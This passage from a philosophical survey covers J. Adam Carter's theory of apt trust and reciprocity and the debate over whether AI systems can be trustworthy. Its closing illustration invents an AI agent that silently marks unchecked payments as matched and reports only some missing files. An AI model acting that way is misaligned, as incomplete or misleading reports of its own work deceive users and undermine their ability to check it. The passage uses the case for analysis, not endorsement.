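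The rule also helps answer what a lender should do if she reads that her bank is about to fail, which the 2020 paper left unclear. No ordinary rule of lending requires her to watch for a secret cabal of oligarchs, but lenders and borrowers do have to agree on a means of payment that works, so she cannot ignore the news.

Much depends on what the rules are. If patients normally compare the name on the box with what the doctor told them, they would catch some computer faults, which makes the example less clear. Rules can also be bad. During a financial boom it may be customary to invest without reading the accounts, but an investor who follows the custom is still careless. Carter could say that such a custom does not sustain cooperation, since it ends in a crash. He would then be judging trustors by the rules they ought to have, which they may have no easy way of knowing.

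Carter uses this rule to derive an account of the vulnerability that trust requires. In the book, he considers accounts based on the risk the trustor perceives and on objective risk, then offers one based on standards for performance. According to Vesga, even people who trust well remain vulnerable to two kinds of risk. Some risks, like the computer fault, are so remote that no precaution compatible with cooperation could address them. Others can be removed only by weakening or disabling the cooperation. Monitoring is incompatible with trust when it is aimed at removing these risks.

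A babysitter left alone with a child might neglect it, and the parent can rule this out only by not really leaving them alone. The camera does that, while the list of allergies helps the babysitter do her job. The theory therefore separates the two cases correctly, but a hidden camera complicates matters because it disrupts nothing as long as the babysitter never finds out. Carter would presumably say that the parent has stopped doing her own part, because she no longer leaves the child's safety to someone else. This is plausible, but it explains what is wrong with the camera by appealing to what trusting involves, which Vesga thinks Carter has not explained.

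### Cooperation under threat

Vesga also objects to Carter's claim that trust occurs throughout human cooperation. If two people cook a meal together, each has to count on the other to do their part. They may be friends, they may be acting selfishly, or one may have threatened the other, and in each case their actions can be skilful and mutually dependent. Some philosophers explain conventions by selfish motives that happen to align, and social norms by implicit threats. But Carter says that trust is defective or absent when only a threat makes people do what they were trusted to do. If so, either much cooperation takes place without proper trust, or he has a richer notion of cooperation in mind than he has explained.

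Carter could answer this objection. On his theory, if a borrower repays only because of a threat, the lender's reliance succeeds but her trust does not, even if the borrower is trustworthy. He could likewise say that the frightened cook and the bully cooperate by relying on each other, and that trust belongs to cooperation that is working as it should. Selfishness need not raise the same problem, because on Hawley's view a selfish cook can still be trustworthy as long as she meets her commitments, whatever her motive.

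Cases with a threat in the background are harder. Courts stand behind almost every bank loan, and most borrowers know it, but Carter would not want to conclude that banks never successfully trust their customers. He can avoid this by asking what explains a particular repayment. Trustworthiness explains it when the borrower would have paid without the threat, but not when she pays only because the bailiffs have arrived. Many borrowers probably fall between the two, and it may be impossible even for them to say how much the threat influenced them.

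## 2022–2026: what a trustee must achieve, and whether an AI can

In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, which appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2023, Carter turned from the trustor to the trustee. He complains that philosophers study how trustors act but treat trustworthiness only as a disposition. Baier, Jones and Zac Cogley take it to be a disposition to fulfil commitments out of goodwill, and Hawley, a disposition to avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled. Carter thinks a trustor wants the trustee not only to have the right disposition but also to act on it this time.

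Suppose you lend money to a trustworthy friend. If bad luck stops her from repaying you, your trust has failed, however trustworthy she is. Now suppose she repays you, but only because somebody threatened her. Carter holds that your trust still falls short, even though she is trustworthy and you have your money back, because her trustworthiness does not explain the repayment. A trustworthy person might need a threat if trustworthiness, like the other competences in Sosa's model, allows for occasional failures. Your friend was about to let you down for once, and the threat prevented it.

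### Matching achievements

Carter calls the trustee's response to trust "reciprocity". Like trust, it is an attempt, and it is apt when it succeeds through the trustee's trustworthiness. Apt trust and apt reciprocity are both achievements, and cooperation works fully only when they occur together.

Carter takes this structure from Timothy Williamson's view of practical reasoning. A belief should fit the world, and people carry out an intention by making the world fit it. For Williamson, practical reasoning works well only when people act on what they know. It falls short if they believe something without knowing it, or intend to do something and fail. In cooperation, the trustor tries to fit her reliance to what the trustee will do, and the trustee tries to fit her actions to that reliance.

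Suppose a man in a village of tricksters blindly trusts someone who happens to be the one honest person there. Her honest response is an achievement, but his choice of her is not. An objector might say that nothing was wrong with the exchange, since she did everything she should. Carter replies that the exchange deserves nearly full marks, but that we still need a way to describe what was missing on the man's side.

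Carter uses an online repayment to show how a trustee can fall short. A borrower carefully enters the right bank details, but one glitch diverts the money and a second sends it back to the right account. Her reciprocity is successful and competent but not apt, like the shot with the two gusts of wind. Without the second glitch, it would have been competent but unsuccessful. If she tries to send the money to the wrong account but sends it to the right one by mistake, her reciprocity is successful but incompetent. In the worst case, she deliberately sends it to the wrong account.

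Earlier in the paper, Carter says that a borrower who tries to cheat but repays by accident satisfies the lender's reliance but not her trust. This is hard to reconcile with treating the accidental repayment as successful reciprocity. Under Carter's formal standard, a trustee reciprocates successfully if and only if she takes care of the task as entrusted, and he uses the same condition for the success of the trust. If the accidental repayment is successful reciprocity, the lender's trust should have succeeded too.

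The phrase "as entrusted" seems to have two readings. On the thin reading, it covers only what the lender asked for, such as the right sum by the right date. On the thick reading, the borrower must also repay because she is trustworthy. The thick reading fits the loan under threat, but it rules out reciprocity that is successful but incompetent, because success would already require trustworthiness.

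On the thin reading, a person's trust in an AI system succeeds whenever the system does the task the way she wanted. On the thick reading, the system must also be trustworthy, so we would need to know what it means for a machine to be trustworthy. Carter's account also leaves room for other philosophers to require that the trustee act from goodwill or believe they have a commitment. If goodwill is necessary and an AI has none, trust in it always fails, even when the system works well.

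### Obligations without a psychology

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), Carter's Glasgow colleagues Simion and Kelp try to explain how a machine could be trustworthy. They reject accounts based on goodwill or virtue as too human-centred. They argue that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer does not seem to depend on whether the car has a good character. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and claim that an AI has obligations because it has functions.

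A thing has a design function if its designer intended it to do something. It has an etiological function if things of its kind have done something useful in the past, and this helps explain why they still exist. Hearts have the etiological function of pumping blood. Knives have both kinds, since people designed them to cut and kept making them because they did. A heart that does not beat properly is not working as it should, and in this modest sense it fails to meet an obligation.

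When the two kinds of function conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. Suppose a design flaw leaves a cancer-diagnosis system unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as designed, but such systems exist because they find tumours, so it is less trustworthy than one that can recognise them. Simion and Kelp also use functions to explain why the requirements for trustworthy AI vary. A credit-scoring system should plausibly be explainable, since people need to know why they were refused a mortgage, but a diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients who could not follow the explanation.

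In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (2023), Carter agrees with much of Simion and Kelp's account. He thinks it would be uncharitable to object that only a being with a mind can have obligations. Many human obligations depend on human psychology, such as those that come from agreements, but Simion and Kelp need only the kind that a heart has to pump blood. Carter questions how many AI systems the account can handle.

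He says it works well for cancer diagnosis and for FaceNet, which identifies faces, because developers train such systems to represent something accurately. But most of the AI systems attracting attention when he wrote were designed with other aims. DeepMind's AlphaCode was designed to write useful code. ChatGPT, as Carter described it in early 2023, was designed to converse fluently even where fluency conflicted with accuracy. YouTube's recommender system was designed to keep people watching, and research Carter co-wrote linked this aim to its recommendations of conspiracy videos.

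Carter thinks this leaves Simion and Kelp with a dilemma. If every function can generate the relevant obligations, the recommender only has to be as good as possible at keeping people watching to be maximally trustworthy, which he considers unacceptable. If only functions of accurate representation count, the recommender is no longer trustworthy, but neither is AlphaCode, and he sees no good reason to treat the two alike.

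### A trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators*, count every function when judging trustworthiness and accept the implications. They say the recommender can be maximally trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but isn't trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. The killing is abhorrent, but it counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member. We may be morally required to change the recommender or stop using it, but in their view this has no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

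This is consistent, but it doesn't help a viewer who wants to know whether she can trust the recommendations. In *Trustworthy AI: a plea for modest anthropocentrism*, Nyrup (2023) raises a similar problem about systems that reliably fulfil their functions but work against the interests of the people who trust them. He proposes that an AI's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. Kelp and Simion doubt this would help. If the practice is recommending watchable videos, the recommender may play its role perfectly. If playing a human-like role makes a machine subject to moral norms, those norms would also apply to the machines that replaced factory workers.

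Carter's theory suggests a simpler answer, although he does not give it in this exchange. Three-place trust always involves a particular trustor and task, so we can ask who entrusted the recommender with what. The company wants it to keep people watching, and it does. A viewer may instead entrust it with finding accurate videos about the climate, and her trust fails whenever it recommends inaccurate ones to keep her watching. AlphaCode is different because its users want the useful code that its developers trained it to produce. The gang member resembles the recommender, since his boss can trust him with a killing but the victim could not have trusted him with their safety.

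This answer distinguishes AlphaCode from the recommender without requiring either to have a representational function. It doesn't establish whether a system is trustworthy overall, which will disappoint regulators who want to certify AI as trustworthy. It also assumes that the system is a trustee, though the viewer may only be relying on it.

Another commentator, Fei Song, presses that last point. She thinks trust differs from reliance because a trustee can betray us, and she objects that Simion and Kelp's account implies that an AI can too. Simion and Kelp are not sure that it does, but they do not find the idea that an AI could betray us absurd. They interpret Hawley's example of the colleague with the extra lunch as a contrast between two kinds of expectation. We may predict that he will bring food without thinking that he ought to. An AI has functions, so there are things it ought to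 do, and we may have the second kind of expectation about it.

This seems too quick. On their account, a heart that beats irregularly also fails to do what it ought to, but a patient who says that his heart has betrayed him is probably speaking loosely. They argue more convincingly that people talk of trusting their own car and distrusting a neighbour's old wreck, and that anyone who denies that such trust exists must explain this talk away. They also argue that patients may refuse to rely on a good diagnostic system unless they trust it. That would be a reason to encourage confidence in such systems, but it doesn't show that the confidence would be trust.

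### What Carter says about trusting AI

Carter says little directly about the question. His 2020 paper is only about trust between people and does not dispute Jones's restriction of trust to agents. In a footnote to the 2023 note, he recognises that some philosophers think trust is essentially human and would talk of reliable AI instead of trustworthy AI. He assumes, without argument, that an account of trustworthiness should in principle extend to AI, and says in another footnote that his own account is "arguably" not too human-centred to do so. In the final chapter of his book, "Conclusions and a Research Agenda", he includes whether we can trust non-humans, and AI models in particular, among the questions for future work.

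The hardest part of extending the theory to AI is probably the trustee's side, because reciprocity is an attempt and an attempt needs an aim. Carter allows for aims that are not conscious intentions. He says beliefs have an aim even though nobody intends them to, and he explains the aim of implicit trust in terms of function. If the same is true of reciprocity, an AI system could get its aim from its training.

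But a climbing rope has the function of holding a climber, so this argument may imply that the rope is a trustee too. Carter could exclude the rope on the grounds that it does not respond to anyone's trust. It holds whatever somebody ties to it, whereas an AI system changes its behavior in response to the user's requests. This difference seems important, though a thermostat also responds to what its owner wants, and few people would call it a trustee.

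The University of Glasgow lists two more recent papers by Carter on related questions, *Can AI believe?* (2024, with Oscar Piedrahita) and *Who acts when the machine decides?* (2026), which is about intentional action and AI agents. If doing something as entrusted requires believing that one has a commitment, an AI without beliefs could never act as entrusted. An AI agent looks less like a trustee if the person using it is the one who really acts. Carter is also leading a 2025–2030 project on know-how, with a framework meant to apply to both artificial and biological intelligence. If the project succeeds, it could help explain what competence is in an artificial trustee.

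### Vacuum cleaners and ropes

Other philosophers have given much more definite answers. Simion and Kelp report that Mark Ryan thinks no account of trust properly so called applies to AI and that we should speak only of relying on it. In a summary of Ryan's paper *In AI We Trust*, Andrea Pedeferri (2021) explains that Ryan was criticizing guidelines from the European Commission's expert group that assumed AI has the capacity to be trusted. Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) gives the usual reasons for such a view: a robotic vacuum cleaner has no goodwill towards us and no commitments, and it would be unreasonable to feel betrayed by it.

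At the other extreme, Nguyen thinks we can trust ropes and even the ground we walk on. According to Viehoff, Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it without asking whether it will fail, and to be disposed to dismiss such questions. We can plainly take this attitude toward a rope. Philip Nickel's account of trust in medical AI lies in between. A doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something that matters and expects it to serve its purpose, but if it fails, she should blame its designer.

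Carter is neutral about what "as entrusted" requires, so his theory could fit either Ryan's conclusion or one closer to Nickel's. If a trustee needs goodwill, Ryan is probably right about present systems. If a trustee only needs to do the task the way the trustor wanted, Nickel's doctor can trust the system, and her trust succeeds when the diagnosis is good. Nguyen's view is harder to combine with Carter's, since an unquestioning attitude needn't be an attempt to achieve anything.

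Viehoff notices that restricting trust to agents has a drawback, because it also restricts distrust. For Carter, to distrust is to refrain from trusting while aiming to trust well. If nobody can trust an AI, someone who carefully decides not to give one access to her bank account is not distrusting it in this sense, though most people would say she is. Ryan could answer that she is declining to rely on it, which may be all she needs to do.

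### An illustration: the treasurer's AI agent

An invented case shows how Carter's standards would apply if an AI can be a trustee. Priya, the treasurer of a small charity, uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. She asks it to match last year's 240 payments against 12 monthly bank statements and to tell her about any it cannot match. It matches 237 and lists the other three. On the thin reading, her trust has succeeded.

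Suppose instead that the March statement is missing. The agent marks all 20 payments from March as matched and does not mention the gap. Even if the payments turn out to be correct, the agent has not done what Priya entrusted it to do. Her reliance has succeeded because the accounts are accurate, but her trust has failed. The case would be different if the agent had declined at the start to check March without the statement, because Carter distinguishes refusing to take on an obligation from taking it on and then betraying the trust.

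Priya's competence depends on how often her trust in such cases would succeed. Suppose the agent does this kind of job as asked 95% of the time when it has every statement and 60% of the time when one is missing, and a fifth of the folders lack a statement. A treasurer who hands over folders without looking would succeed 88% of the time. Priya counts the statements first and finds any that are missing, so she would succeed 95% of the time. Carter sets no threshold for competence, so the careless treasurer may also qualify, but Priya is better at trusting the agent.

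If the agent does the job properly because Priya chose it well and gave it what it needed, her trust is apt. But the provider might have been short of computing power that day and passed her job to a much weaker model, which usually does such work badly but happened to get it right. Her trust would then be successful and competent but not apt, like Inspector Pazzi's.

For her trust to be convictively apt, Priya must also soundly judge that this is the kind of job where she can tell whether to trust the agent, and delegate because of that judgment. She has kept accounts for years and knows where such work goes wrong. She knows much less about tax disputes, so she would not hand one over just because the bookkeeping went well. If she decided by tossing a coin, like Sherlock, her trust would not be guided by her judgment, even if that judgment were sound.

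All this assumes that Priya can tell when her trust has succeeded, which may be difficult. If a missing file blocks part of a job and the agent does not mention it, the result can look finished.

Suppose Priya gives an agent 100 jobs and it meets an obstacle in 20 of them. If it always tells her, it does what she asked every time. If it tells her about only half, her trust fails 10 times, but she may see no failures and conclude that she is an excellent judge of AI agents. Redoing every job would reveal the gaps, but then she would hardly be trusting the agent with the work. She could instead check a few finished jobs to estimate how often it fails to report an obstacle.

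But what Priya learns about one version of the model may not apply to the next. If the old model nearly always mentioned missing files, she could reasonably assume nothing was missing when it mentioned none. If its replacement mentions them less often, the same habit makes her a worse trustor, even though she has not changed. A friend's character can change too, but usually more slowly.

Suppose Priya's provider adds instructions to report missing files, and her agent tells her about the missing March statement only because of them. On the thick reading, whether this shows that the agent is trustworthy depends on what counts as the trustee. If the trustee is the whole product, the instructions are part of what makes it trustworthy. If the trustee is the underlying model, they are an outside influence that made up for its failing, much like the threat that made the borrower pay. We can usually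 tell a borrower from the person threatening her, but it is much less clear which parts of an AI product belong to the trustee.
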